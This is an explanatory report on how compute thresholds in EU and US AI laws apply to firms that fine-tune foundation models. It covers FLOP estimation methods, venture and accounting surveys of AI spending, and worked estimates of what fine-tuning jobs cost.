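# Fine-tuning costs and the reach of compute-based AI laws

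## How firms adapt AI models and why laws count computation

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that other people can adapt to many tasks. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few firms build one. The rest use another developer's model as it comes or adapt it to their own work. The European Union and several US states have passed AI laws that place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Such a rule is easy to apply to a company that trains a large model from scratch, but harder to apply to a firm that trains a finished model a little further.

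### Pretraining and what comes after it

A foundation model is a large network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training means adjusting those weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images or audio, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the model's predictions are wrong. This stage gives the model its general abilities. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

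Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, whether the original developer does it or another firm. It needs much less computation than pretraining but a good deal of human labour. Until about 2025, models improved largely because developers made them bigger and pretrained them on more data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains since then have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

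### Using a model that someone else trained

The simplest way for a firm to use an AI model is through an API, which is paid remote access. The firm sends its text to the provider's computers and gets an answer back. A retailer can build a customer-service chatbot this way without holding a copy of the model. If the developer has published the weights (an open-weight model), the firm can instead self-host, which means downloading the weights and running the model on computers it owns or rents. Both arrangements use computation every time the model answers, and the bill can be large, but neither involves training, so the weights stay the same.

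In fine-tuning, a firm takes an existing model, called the base model, and trains it further on its own material, which changes the weights. Uptime Institute's *Advances in fine-tuning reduce total volume of AI training* (2026) reports that interest in fine-tuning is growing among organisations that want a model fitted to their needs, and that it requires orders of magnitude fewer resources than training from scratch. An earlier Uptime Institute briefing (2026) concludes that building a foundation model is impractical and unnecessary for most enterprises.

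Fine-tuning takes several forms, which need different amounts of computation. In supervised fine-tuning, the firm supplies worked examples, such as questions with good answers or medical scans with correct readings, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives a score for each. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, which suits mathematics and code because a program can test whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning needs more computation per training example because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them.

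Either form can work through an adapter, a small set of added weights that the firm trains while the base model's weights stay fixed. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose one layer of the model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers. Full fine-tuning may alter all of them. LoRA instead writes the change as the product of two thin tables, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and trains only those 65,536 numbers. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, 37.7 million adapter weights, or about one for every 4,600 in the model, were enough to match full fine-tuning on two standard tests, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). LoRA reduces computation by far less than this ratio suggests, because all the training text still has to run through the whole frozen model.

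Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have obtained highly capable students using as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Much of the student's ability then depends on computation that somebody else paid for to train the teacher.

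### Counting operations

These laws measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a whole training process. It is a quantity, like the distance on a car's odometer, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Confusion between the two measures is common enough to appear in policy analysis. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, expands the abbreviation as operations per second, although the thresholds it discusses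 are totals.

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. A rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers that a developer knows in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments into which software splits the training text. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When the model processes a token and makes its prediction, each parameter is used in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more and brings the total to six.

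The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The product, 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same formula, fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens of a firm's own documents would take about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, three millionths as much.

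The rule holds for dense transformers, the standard design in which every parameter works on every token. Some newer models send each token through only part of the network, so researchers count only the active parameters. Other kinds of post-training need extra terms. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides the computation for reinforcement learning into three parts. The model generates sample answers, a reference copy of the model processes them for comparison, and the model is then trained on them. The first two parts each take two operations per parameter for each generated token and the third takes six, for a total of about ten. For distillation, *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds two operations per teacher parameter for each token that the teacher scores. For adapter training, the same paper counts all of the model's parameters,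 including the adapter's.

A firm that does not know its token count can estimate its computation from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission accepts either method and applies the hardware method to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At half of peak speed, the total is roughly 10^23 FLOP.

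### Why lawmakers chose compute

A regulator who worries about dangerous AI would like to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. By then it is too late to ask for precautions during training. Companies know the approximate number of operations before training begins, because a run on thousands of chips costs millions of dollars and they plan it closely. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company can see how much its customer's chips have worked without looking at the customer's data or model design.

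Compute is a useful measure only if it is related to a model's ability, and the evidence for that comes from scaling studies. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. With the exponent they fitted, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. The drop is modest, but it was so regular over many orders of magnitude that people came to accept compute as a stand-in for ability. This relationship also makes the measure hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model if the method stays the same.

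Later evidence supports the link between training compute and capability, but shows that it weakens towards the upper end of the compute range, where the highest legal thresholds lie. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Scores rise with compute, but among major developers the slope for models in the upper half of the compute range is less than half as steep as in the lower half. Scores also depend on which developer built the model.

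Counting computation also spares small developers, because larger training runs cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. These figures assume a price of $1.80 an hour for an NVIDIA H100, which they call optimistic, and exclude staff and earlier experiments. A startup or university group will seldom spend that much on one run, and the companies that do can afford to write reports for a regulator. This protection weakens over time, however, because the same number of operations becomes cheaper as chips improve.

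Even defenders of compute thresholds treat compute as a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is loose. A model's danger also depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore want a threshold to serve only as an initial filter. They would require a company that crosses it to notify the authorities and test its model, and the safeguards required would depend on the test results. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms once they pass 45 million monthly users.

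*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after he vetoed an AI safety bill, reaches largely the same conclusion. It accepts compute as an easy first screen but advises against using it alone. One reason is that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given result, so thresholds may need frequent revision. Another is that compute does not measure how widely people use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a training threshold can identify models that may be highly capable but does not govern what happens after training ends.

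There are three main thresholds. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The principal US state laws use 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that dates back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Few models reach the upper two. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 as of May 2026.

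### The difficulty with fine-tuning

All of this reasoning concerns pretraining, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge, and they recommend that the law count only pretraining compute. They argue that the scaling studies relate performance to pretraining compute, so nobody has shown what a total that includes fine-tuning would predict. Fine-tuning also uses little compute compared with pretraining, so including it would barely change the total. And a single base model may have many fine-tuned versions, most of them made by firms other than its developer. Measuring and reporting the compute for each version would heavily burden those firms and multiply the number of companies under supervision.

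Yet the same paper cites estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model much more capable while adding very little to the compute count. Heim and Koessler propose that legislators allow for later improvement when they set the threshold, and that developers fine-tune a model during safety tests to bring out its full abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes a compatible approach, using a base model's pretraining compute to estimate how well its post-trained versions can perform. The EU's legislators instead listed fine-tuning among the activities that count towards the total.

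A downstream modifier is a firm that fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model made by someone else. Whether a compute threshold covers such a firm depends on whose operations the law counts. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the base model took that much to pretrain, and the firm adds 10^18. If the law counts every operation used to make the model, the firm may be in the same class as the original developer after an afternoon of fine-tuning. If only the firm's own operations count, its total is ten million times smaller than the threshold.

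Spending figures can help show whether a firm that only fine-tunes falls under a law that counts training compute, but only if they separate the cost of training runs from other costs and the law counts the firm's own operations. Spending on chip rental can be converted into a number of operations. At Heim and Koessler's price, 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, which a medium-sized company can easily afford. But API fees and most self-hosting costs pay for generating answers, and a fine-tuning budget may go largely to staff and data.

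## What surveys show firms spend on models and fine-tuning

Surveys of business spending on AI seldom report fine-tuning separately. Most combine it with API fees and the cost of running models, and those that do separate out training group fine-tuning with pretraining. Many come from venture capital firms, which own stakes in the AI companies whose sales they are estimating. The surveys show roughly what large enterprises and AI startups pay in total, but it is much harder to establish how much of that goes to fine-tuning.

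### The $7 million average for 2023

*16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI* (Wang and Xu, 2024), from the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reported that companies spent an average of $7 million in 2023 on foundation model APIs, self-hosting and fine-tuning combined. Wang and Xu spoke with dozens of leaders at Fortune 500 companies and other top enterprises and surveyed 70 more, in industries including banking, healthcare and energy. They give the average for "the dozens of companies we spoke to", so it may not include the survey responses. Nearly all of these companies planned to spend two to five times as much in 2024.

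These were large enterprises, so the average doesn't show what a startup spends. It is also a mean, which a few heavy spenders can pull far above what most firms pay. Wang and Xu give no median, but their estimate of the whole market suggests that $7 million was high even for a big company. They estimate that revenue from model APIs, including fine-tuning, was running at $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year at the end of 2023. If every Fortune 500 company had spent $7 million, the total would have been $3.5 billion. Self-hosting may explain part of the gap, because the average includes it and the market estimate does not. But the market estimate also includes spending by startups and thousands of other businesses, so the Fortune 500 accounted for only part of it.

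For compute laws, the main problem is that the average does not separate fine-tuning from other AI spending. A company that paid $7 million in API fees and trained nothing counts the same as one that spent it all on training. At the chip price Heim and Koessler assume, $7 million would buy a training run of about 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The sum is also not far below the $10 million threshold for fine-tuned models in SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, but that threshold would have applied to the cost of fine-tuning one model, not to a firm's total AI spending.

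Wang and Xu give some clues about how firms divided their spending. Among the enterprises they surveyed, 72 per cent reached their models through an API and over a quarter self-hosted, probably to run open-weight models. Most chose not to train a model from scratch. They either fine-tuned an open model or used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt without changing its weights. Model developers also earned a sizable part of their 2023 revenue from professional services, typically building custom models, so some of what enterprises paid API providers may have paid for training work.

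The $7 million seems to exclude most staff costs. One executive told Wang and Xu that models were "probably a quarter of the cost of building use cases" and that development made up most of the rest.

The article is for founders who want to sell AI products to enterprises, and it calls the market a massive opportunity. A16z invests in such founders, which is a reason for caution about its forecasts, but less so about the past spending that companies reported.

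### Later surveys of large enterprises

A16z has repeated the exercise twice. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with more than two dozen enterprise buyers and a survey of 100 chief information officers in 15 industries. On average, the officers expected their spending on language models to grow by about 75 per cent in the following year. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. All the companies had revenue of at least $500 million, and 88 per cent had more than $1 billion. They spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models and expected to spend about $11.6 million in 2026.

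Although a16z's figures for 2023 and 2025 are both $7 million, charts from its later surveys show that spending did not stay flat in between. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, gives the 2025 survey's averages as $2.5 million in 2024 and $7 million by May 2025. If the same enterprises had averaged $7 million in 2023 and then at least doubled their budgets, they could not have averaged $2.5 million a year later. Most likely, a16z surveyed different companies. Its first group consisted of leading enterprises, interviewed when few firms had serious AI budgets. a16z may also have defined spending differently, since only the 2024 article names self-hosting and fine-tuning as part of the total.

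The text of the 2026 survey also seems to conflict with its charts. The text describes a rise from about $4.5 million to about $7 million over two years, but The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, which takes its figures from the charts, gives $2.5 million in 2024 and $7 million in 2025. Companies had forecast growth of only 80 per cent, according to the article, which would have taken spending from $2.5 million to $4.5 million. The $4.5 million in a16z's text may therefore be what companies had expected to spend in 2025. Either way, the figures are too inconsistent to support a precise growth rate.

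A16z acknowledges the limits of the 2026 sample. An outside company chose the executives from its own database and included only those whose firms were already using AI, so the results may over-represent advanced users. The executives reported their own spending, and nobody checked it against accounts. A16z also discloses that it is an investor in OpenAI.

Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, invests in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Its annual report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimates that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at US enterprises that already used AI tools, and combined their answers with a model of what AI vendors earn. It estimates that companies spent $19 billion of the total on applications such as coding assistants,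 $12.5 billion on model APIs, $4 billion on what Menlo calls model training infrastructure, and $1.5 billion on tools for storing data and connecting it to models.

The total excludes chips and what companies pay Amazon, Google, Microsoft and specialist hosts to run models. It therefore omits most self-hosting costs, which a16z's $7 million for 2023 includes. Because the two firms' figures cover different costs, multiplying or dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful result.

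The two investors also disagree about which company leads in enterprise spending on language models. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic received 40 per cent of that spending in 2025 and OpenAI 27 per cent. In the a16z survey of January 2026, OpenAI's share was about 56 per cent. Each investor found that the company it had backed was ahead. Their methods could explain this without any bad faith, since a16z left out AI coding startups, which buy heavily from Anthropic, and Menlo weighted its answers by the size of enterprises and startup applications. Still, readers should allow a wide margin around either firm's figures.

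Spending was still growing in mid-2026, often faster than firms had planned. McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of survey respondents had exceeded their AI budgets.

### What startups spend

Most startups pay very little for AI. Kruze Consulting, an accounting firm for venture-backed startups, examined the books of more than 1,000 of them for *How Startups are using AI* (2024). By August 2024, about 70 per cent were paying for at least one AI tool. Those that paid spent an average of $5,000 to $6,000 a month, but the median was just over $130, enough for about six ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 each. A small number of firms with large API bills accounted for most of the spending.

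There was already a wide gap between average and median spending in 2023. Kruze's records for that year, reported by The Information, show that more than 800 startups spent an average of $2,600 a month on OpenAI's products and a median of $80. a16z has published nothing to show whether spending is as uneven among large enterprises. If it is, the typical enterprise in a16z's first survey spent far less than $7 million.

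Kruze also has a commercial interest, since it sells accounting to startups and the AI company Perplexity is a client. But it uses records of payments its clients have already made, which are harder to get wrong than an executive's estimate. The records are less useful here because they mix subscriptions with API fees and don't list fine-tuning separately. A startup that fine-tuned a model on rented chips might have recorded the cost under hosting.

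According to Kruze Consulting's *AI Compute Costs* (2024), computing and hosting costs at its AI clients rose from 24 to 50 per cent of revenue within a year, while those at other software startups stayed at about 18 per cent. AI companies made up just over a fifth of Kruze's 800 or more startup clients but accounted for more than half of the clients' total computing and hosting expenses. Some of these AI companies were building their own language models and others were running someone else's model for their customers, but Kruze does not separate the costs of the two activities.

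Academic researchers have surveyed AI startups for several years, but not about spending on models and fine-tuning. *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* (Impink, Sako and Seamans, 2024) presents the sixth round of the AI Startup Survey, which Boston University hosts, and gives no spending figures. In past rounds, 83 per cent of the startups reported using their customers' data to train their AI models, and 37 per cent named training data as the most important thing for their success. Training here covers every kind of machine learning, including small models that predict sales or detect fraud, so the 83 per cent does not measure how many startups fine-tune foundation models.

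a16z's *The AI Application Spending Report* uses payments that startups made through Mercury, a banking service. It ranks the application companies that received the money, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, and does not cover fine-tuning.

For a startup whose product depends on a language model, API fees can be the largest cost. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* describes Lindy, a San Francisco company that makes AI assistants for email and calendars. Its founder, Flo Crivello, said in July 2026 that the company had been paying Anthropic more than it paid its staff of over two dozen.

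### Budgets at companies that build AI products

The most detailed breakdown comes from ICONIQ, an investment firm that surveys software companies building AI products. These companies are more likely than banks or retailers to fine-tune models. ICONIQ surveyed 300 executives in April 2025 for its *2025 State of AI Report* (2025). Nearly nine in ten worked at companies based in North America, and some of the companies were in ICONIQ's own portfolio.

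The executives divided their AI budgets into seven categories. Model training took 8 per cent at companies whose main AI product had not yet launched and 12 per cent at those with a product already growing in the market. Running models took 4 per cent before launch and about 10 per cent later. A separate category for AI infrastructure and cloud services took 13 to 24 per cent. People were the largest cost, at 57 per cent before launch and 36 per cent once the product was growing.

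The companies also estimated their training costs in dollars:

| Stage of the main AI product | Average training cost per month | Median annual revenue of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | $163,000 | $38 million |
| Testing with selected users | $249,000 | $125 million |
| On general sale | $1.1 million | $225 million |
| Growing in the market | $1.5 million | $500 million |

These averages come to about $2 million to $18 million a year, far more than anything in Kruze's records. The companies are larger, and the amounts cover all model training. Nearly a third of the respondents said they pretrain models, which can cost many times as much as fine-tuning.

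The averages also may not describe a typical company. If $1.5 million a month is 12 per cent of the AI budget, the whole budget is $12.5 million a month, or $150 million a year. That would be 30 per cent of revenue at a company with the median revenue of $500 million. For products before launch, the same calculation gives an AI budget of about $24 million at companies with median revenue of $38 million. These totals are even harder to believe because companies that had added AI to an existing software business told ICONIQ that they put roughly 10 to 20 per cent of their research and development budgets into AI. A few very large spenders probably raised the dollar averages, as they did in Kruze's data, so the percentages are safer to use.

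Running a trained model to get answers, which the industry calls inference, costs about as much as training it. The same companies reported spending an average of $100,000 a month on inference before launch. Once products were on sale or growing, the averages were between $1 million and $2.3 million a month. When asked which infrastructure costs were hardest to control, 70 per cent put API fees among their top three, and 47 per cent chose training.

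ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report*, based on a survey of more than 300 executives at the same kind of company, found that licensed third-party APIs were the most common way to obtain a model. Companies used 3.3 models on average. As products grew, staff made up a smaller share of costs and inference a larger share. The report's main findings include no new figure for training.

### Payments to AI infrastructure firms

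Payment records can show spending on self-hosting without relying on anyone's memory. Ramp helps more than 50,000 businesses manage their spending and can see which vendors they pay. Its *Inside the rapidly growing, and surprisingly narrow, AI infrastructure market* (2026) identifies 25 specialist firms that rent out AI chips or run models for others. Ramp's customers paid these firms $260 million in the last quarter of 2025, double the previous quarter's total. They paid $430 million to companies that sell access to their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

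The infrastructure money came from only about 1,900 businesses, or fewer than one in 25 of Ramp's customers. They spent an average of $142,000 each in the quarter, while the 21,500 businesses that bought from the model companies spent an average of $20,000. Of the infrastructure customers, 94 per cent were also paying a provider of closed models, whose weights nobody outside the provider can download. Ramp found that companies spending more on one kind of service tended to spend more on the other.

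The averages hide large differences between vendors. Some rent out bare chips, which customers can use to pretrain, fine-tune or run whatever they like. Others run a customer's model on a managed platform, where fine-tuning is often available as an extra. OpenRouter only forwards requests to models that other companies have already set up, and its customers spent an average of about $6,000 each. The average was $2.5 million at Crusoe and $1.7 million at CoreWeave, which both rent out data centre capacity. Customers of such companies are more likely to do serious training work, but they are also more likely to run large customer-facing services that involve no training.

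Ramp cannot tell these uses apart or identify chip rental from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In ICONIQ's survey, 68 per cent of companies did their AI training and inference entirely in the cloud, so Ramp probably misses a large part of the spending on training and inference. Some of the spending it records may be unrelated to language models, since businesses rent the same chips for other kinds of machine learning. Ramp benefits from publicity for its data, but unlike the venture firms, it discloses no stake in the companies it ranks.

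### How much of the money pays for fine-tuning

The main figures cover different activities, so they cannot simply be set side by side.

| Source | Firms and period | Amount | What it includes | Is training separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Xu | Dozens of top enterprises, 2023 | Average of $7 million a year | APIs, self-hosting and fine-tuning | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 Global 2000 companies, 2025 | Average of about $7 million a year | Language models, with applications counted separately | No |
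| Tully and colleagues | US survey and market model, 2025 | $12.5 billion for APIs and $4 billion for training infrastructure | Training by AI laboratories and by other firms; most self-hosting left out | Yes, but not fine-tuning |
| Kruze Consulting | Over 1,000 startups, August 2024 | Average of $5,000 to $6,000 a month; median just over $130 | Subscriptions, APIs and other AI tools | No |
| ICONIQ | 300 executives at AI product companies, April 2025 | Average of $163,000 to $1.5 million a month | All model training, including pretraining | Yes, but not fine-tuning |
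| Ramp | About 1,900 businesses, last quarter of 2025 | Average of $142,000 a quarter | Chip rental and model hosting from 25 specialist firms | No |

By a rough estimate from ICONIQ's percentages, companies that build AI products spend 8 to 12 per cent of their AI budgets on training, or 17 to 19 per cent if staff are left out. Fine-tuning must take less than that on average, because the training category also includes pretraining at nearly a third of the companies. The estimate could still be too low if some respondents put rented training chips under infrastructure and cloud services. Adding that whole category would bring the total to between 21 and 35 per cent of the AI budget, but much of the category surely pays for other things.

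The same survey allows a very rough estimate of how much of the $7 million in a16z's survey might have gone to training. If the enterprises divided their model spending among training, inference and infrastructure in the same proportions as ICONIQ's companies, training would make up 24 to 32 per cent, or $1.7 million to $2.2 million. That is probably too high for most large enterprises, which are not software companies and seldom pretrain. The two surveys are also more than a year apart, and any one enterprise may have spent nothing on training.

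Menlo's market figures suggest a similar limit. The $4 billion for training infrastructure is 11 per cent of the spending Tully and colleagues counted, and about 24 per cent of spending on training infrastructure and model APIs together. But the $4 billion covers both the laboratories that build the leading models and the enterprises that adapt them, so the enterprises' share must be smaller. Fine-tuning services bought from OpenAI or Google might be counted under APIs instead. Kruze's and Ramp's records do not allow even this rough an estimate, because they do not separate training runs from ordinary use of a model.

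Training's share of computing work appears to be falling. In a mid-year survey of 150 technical decision-makers, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that 74 per cent of those at startups said most of their work was inference, up from 48 per cent a year earlier. At enterprises with 5,000 or more employees, 49 per cent said that most or nearly all of their computing was inference, up from 29 per cent. A smaller share does not have to mean less training, because total spending was growing quickly, with Menlo's estimate of spending on model APIs rising from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion over roughly the same period.

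### How many firms fine-tune, and whether the share is rising

Fine-tuning is common among companies that build AI products. In ICONIQ's survey of April 2025, 77 per cent of fast-growing companies said they fine-tuned existing foundation models, as did 61 per cent of the others. Only 13 per cent of respondents counted as fast-growing, so the overall rate was about 63 per cent. In answers to a separate question about techniques, the rate was around two-thirds, with almost no difference between the two groups, which casts some doubt on whether fine-tuning is linked to fast growth. Companies with over $100 million in revenue were more likely to fine-tune or build their own models, probably because they had more money and more demanding customers.

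Most of these companies said they retrained or fine-tuned their models at least once a month, and a fifth did so several times a week. A law that counts each training run separately could treat such a company quite differently from a law that adds up all the training a model has received.

Among large enterprises, fine-tuning seems to have become less popular. When Wang and Xu wrote in early 2024, fine-tuning and RAG were the two usual ways to adapt a model. By mid-2025, Wang and colleagues were hearing that fine-tuning had become less necessary because models were more capable and accepted much longer prompts. A company could put its documents straight into the prompt and get almost the same result. Prompts were also cheaper than fine-tuning and easier to move to a new model, whereas a company that had fine-tuned its old model would have to pay for the work again. The January 2026 survey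 found that enterprises had continued to move away from fine-tuning, towards better prompts and sending each task to the model that suited it. Startups, by contrast, often used fine-tuned open models.

Tully and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about enterprises at the end of 2025. Writing prompts was the most common way to customise a model, followed by RAG. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were "still niche", and mainly the most advanced teams used them. Open-weight models' share of the enterprise market had also fallen from 19 to 11 per cent in a year, which matters because a firm can fine-tune a closed model only if the provider offers this as a service.

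Some surveys make customisation look almost universal because they define it broadly. In September 2024 research, Enterprise Strategy Group, an industry analyst firm, found that only 6 per cent of organisations with generative AI projects were not customising their models. But it counted prompting and RAG as customisation, neither of which changes a model's weights, so the share of these organisations that changed weights could be anywhere from zero to 94 per cent.

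The evidence is split on whether fine-tuning is becoming more common. ICONIQ found that a larger share of AI product companies were fine-tuning in 2025 than a year earlier, though it had expected a decline because base models were improving fast. A16z found the opposite among large enterprises. Both could easily be right, because a software company that sells an AI product gains more from a specialised model than a manufacturer that wants a chatbot for its staff. The Uptime Institute's report of growing interest in fine-tuning fits ICONIQ's result better, though interest is weaker evidence than use. Nobody has yet asked the same kind of firm the same question each year and published the percentages.

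Wang and colleagues thought in 2025 that the share of enterprises that fine-tune might rise again if reinforcement methods spread beyond the AI laboratories. They also found that some companies with very specific needs had never stopped, such as a streaming service that fine-tuned open models to improve its video search.

The use of open-weight models is also growing. The venture investor Tunguz (2025) surveyed 375 technical builders and found that 70 per cent used open models in some way. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026), which summarises ICONIQ's survey from the second quarter of 2026, puts open models' share of the application layer at 40 per cent. These surveys cover people who build AI products, so they do not contradict Menlo's much lower figure for enterprises.

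More firms therefore have access to weights they could fine-tune, but many choose open models simply because they are cheap, and a company can save money this way without training anything. Crivello told NPR that Lindy had moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek-V4, an open Chinese model, because it cost a tenth as much.

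## What a fine-tuning job costs in computation and money

Anyone who knows the size of the base model and the amount of training text can estimate the cost of a single fine-tuning job, which surveys do not show. For an open model of ordinary size, the chip time often costs tens or hundreds of dollars. Preparing the data, paying staff and running the finished model can cost far more.

### From training text to operations

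Supervised fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token still applies. The only new factor is the number of passes. A firm with a small dataset usually runs the model through it several times, and each pass takes as many operations as the last:

fine-tuning compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens in the dataset × passes

Many open models have about 8 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million English words, for three passes takes 6 × 8 billion × 100 million × 3 operations, which is 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. A larger job, such as training a 70-billion-parameter model for one pass on 1 billion tokens, takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 29 times as much. Firms often score the model only on its answers, but it has to process the questions too, so the token count should include both.

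The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This matters little for short texts. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers that are each 4,096 numbers wide, attention adds about 13 per cent to the formula's total when the texts are 8,000 tokens long, and about 210 per cent when they are 128,000 tokens long. A firm that fine-tunes on whole legal files or code repositories may therefore need three times as many operations as the formula gives.

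Adapters cut this computation by about a third. Of the six operations, two produce the model's prediction, two carry the error back through the layers, and two work out how each weight should change. LoRA leaves the base model's weights fixed, so the computer performs the last two only for the small adapter. It still has to carry the error back through the frozen layers, because the adapter's weights sit inside them. The total therefore falls from six operations to about four. With an adapter, the 8-billion-parameter job takes 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP and the 70-billion-parameter job takes 2.8 × 10^20.

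The saving in memory is much larger. In a common set-up for full fine-tuning, each parameter needs about 16 bytes. The weight takes two bytes, and its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction, takes another two. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the training algorithm uses. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. With LoRA, the frozen weights need only two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes in total, and the adapter adds little.

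For a 70-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning needs about 1,120 gigabytes, the memory of 14 H100s, and LoRA needs about 140. With LoRA, compressing the frozen weights to four bits each reduces them to 35 gigabytes, which fits on one chip. All of these methods need more memory for intermediate results. Many firms save space by discarding these results and recalculating them when the error passes back through the model. This adds about two operations per parameter per token, which cancels LoRA's saving in computation but preserves most of its saving in memory.

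### The extra work in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes about ten operations per parameter for each token the model writes, two of them for the writing itself.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 mathematics problems and an 8-billion-parameter model. For supervised fine-tuning, it might supply one worked answer of 2,000 tokens for each problem, and a single pass over those 20 million tokens would take just under 10^18 FLOP. For reinforcement learning, the model might write 16 attempts at each problem, or 320 million tokens in all. At ten operations per parameter per token, this would take 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about 27 times as much, mostly because of the number of attempts.

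Generation also uses the chips inefficiently, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Generation accounts for a fifth of the operations, but it takes half of the chip time if the chips reach 10 per cent of their peak speed while generating and 40 per cent while training.

Scoring the attempts also takes computation. A program that checks a numerical answer needs almost none. If the firm instead has a 70-billion-parameter model read every attempt, the reading alone takes 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP, more than the rest of the job.

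### From operations to dollars

Firms usually rent chips by the hour, so converting computation to dollars also requires knowing how many operations a chip actually performs in an hour and what that hour costs. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real training runs fall well short of that because chips wait for data and for one another. Forty per cent of peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it pretrained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

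989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour

At $2 per chip-hour, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter job takes ten chip-hours and costs about $20. A server with eight H100s would finish it in an hour and a quarter. The 70-billion-parameter job takes 295 chip-hours and costs about $590. Full fine-tuning requires two such servers to hold the model, and they would finish the job in less than a day.

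Small jobs often run less efficiently because short examples of uneven length leave the chips partly idle. At 20 per cent of peak, the two jobs would cost about $40 and $1,180, although the formula would give the same number of operations.

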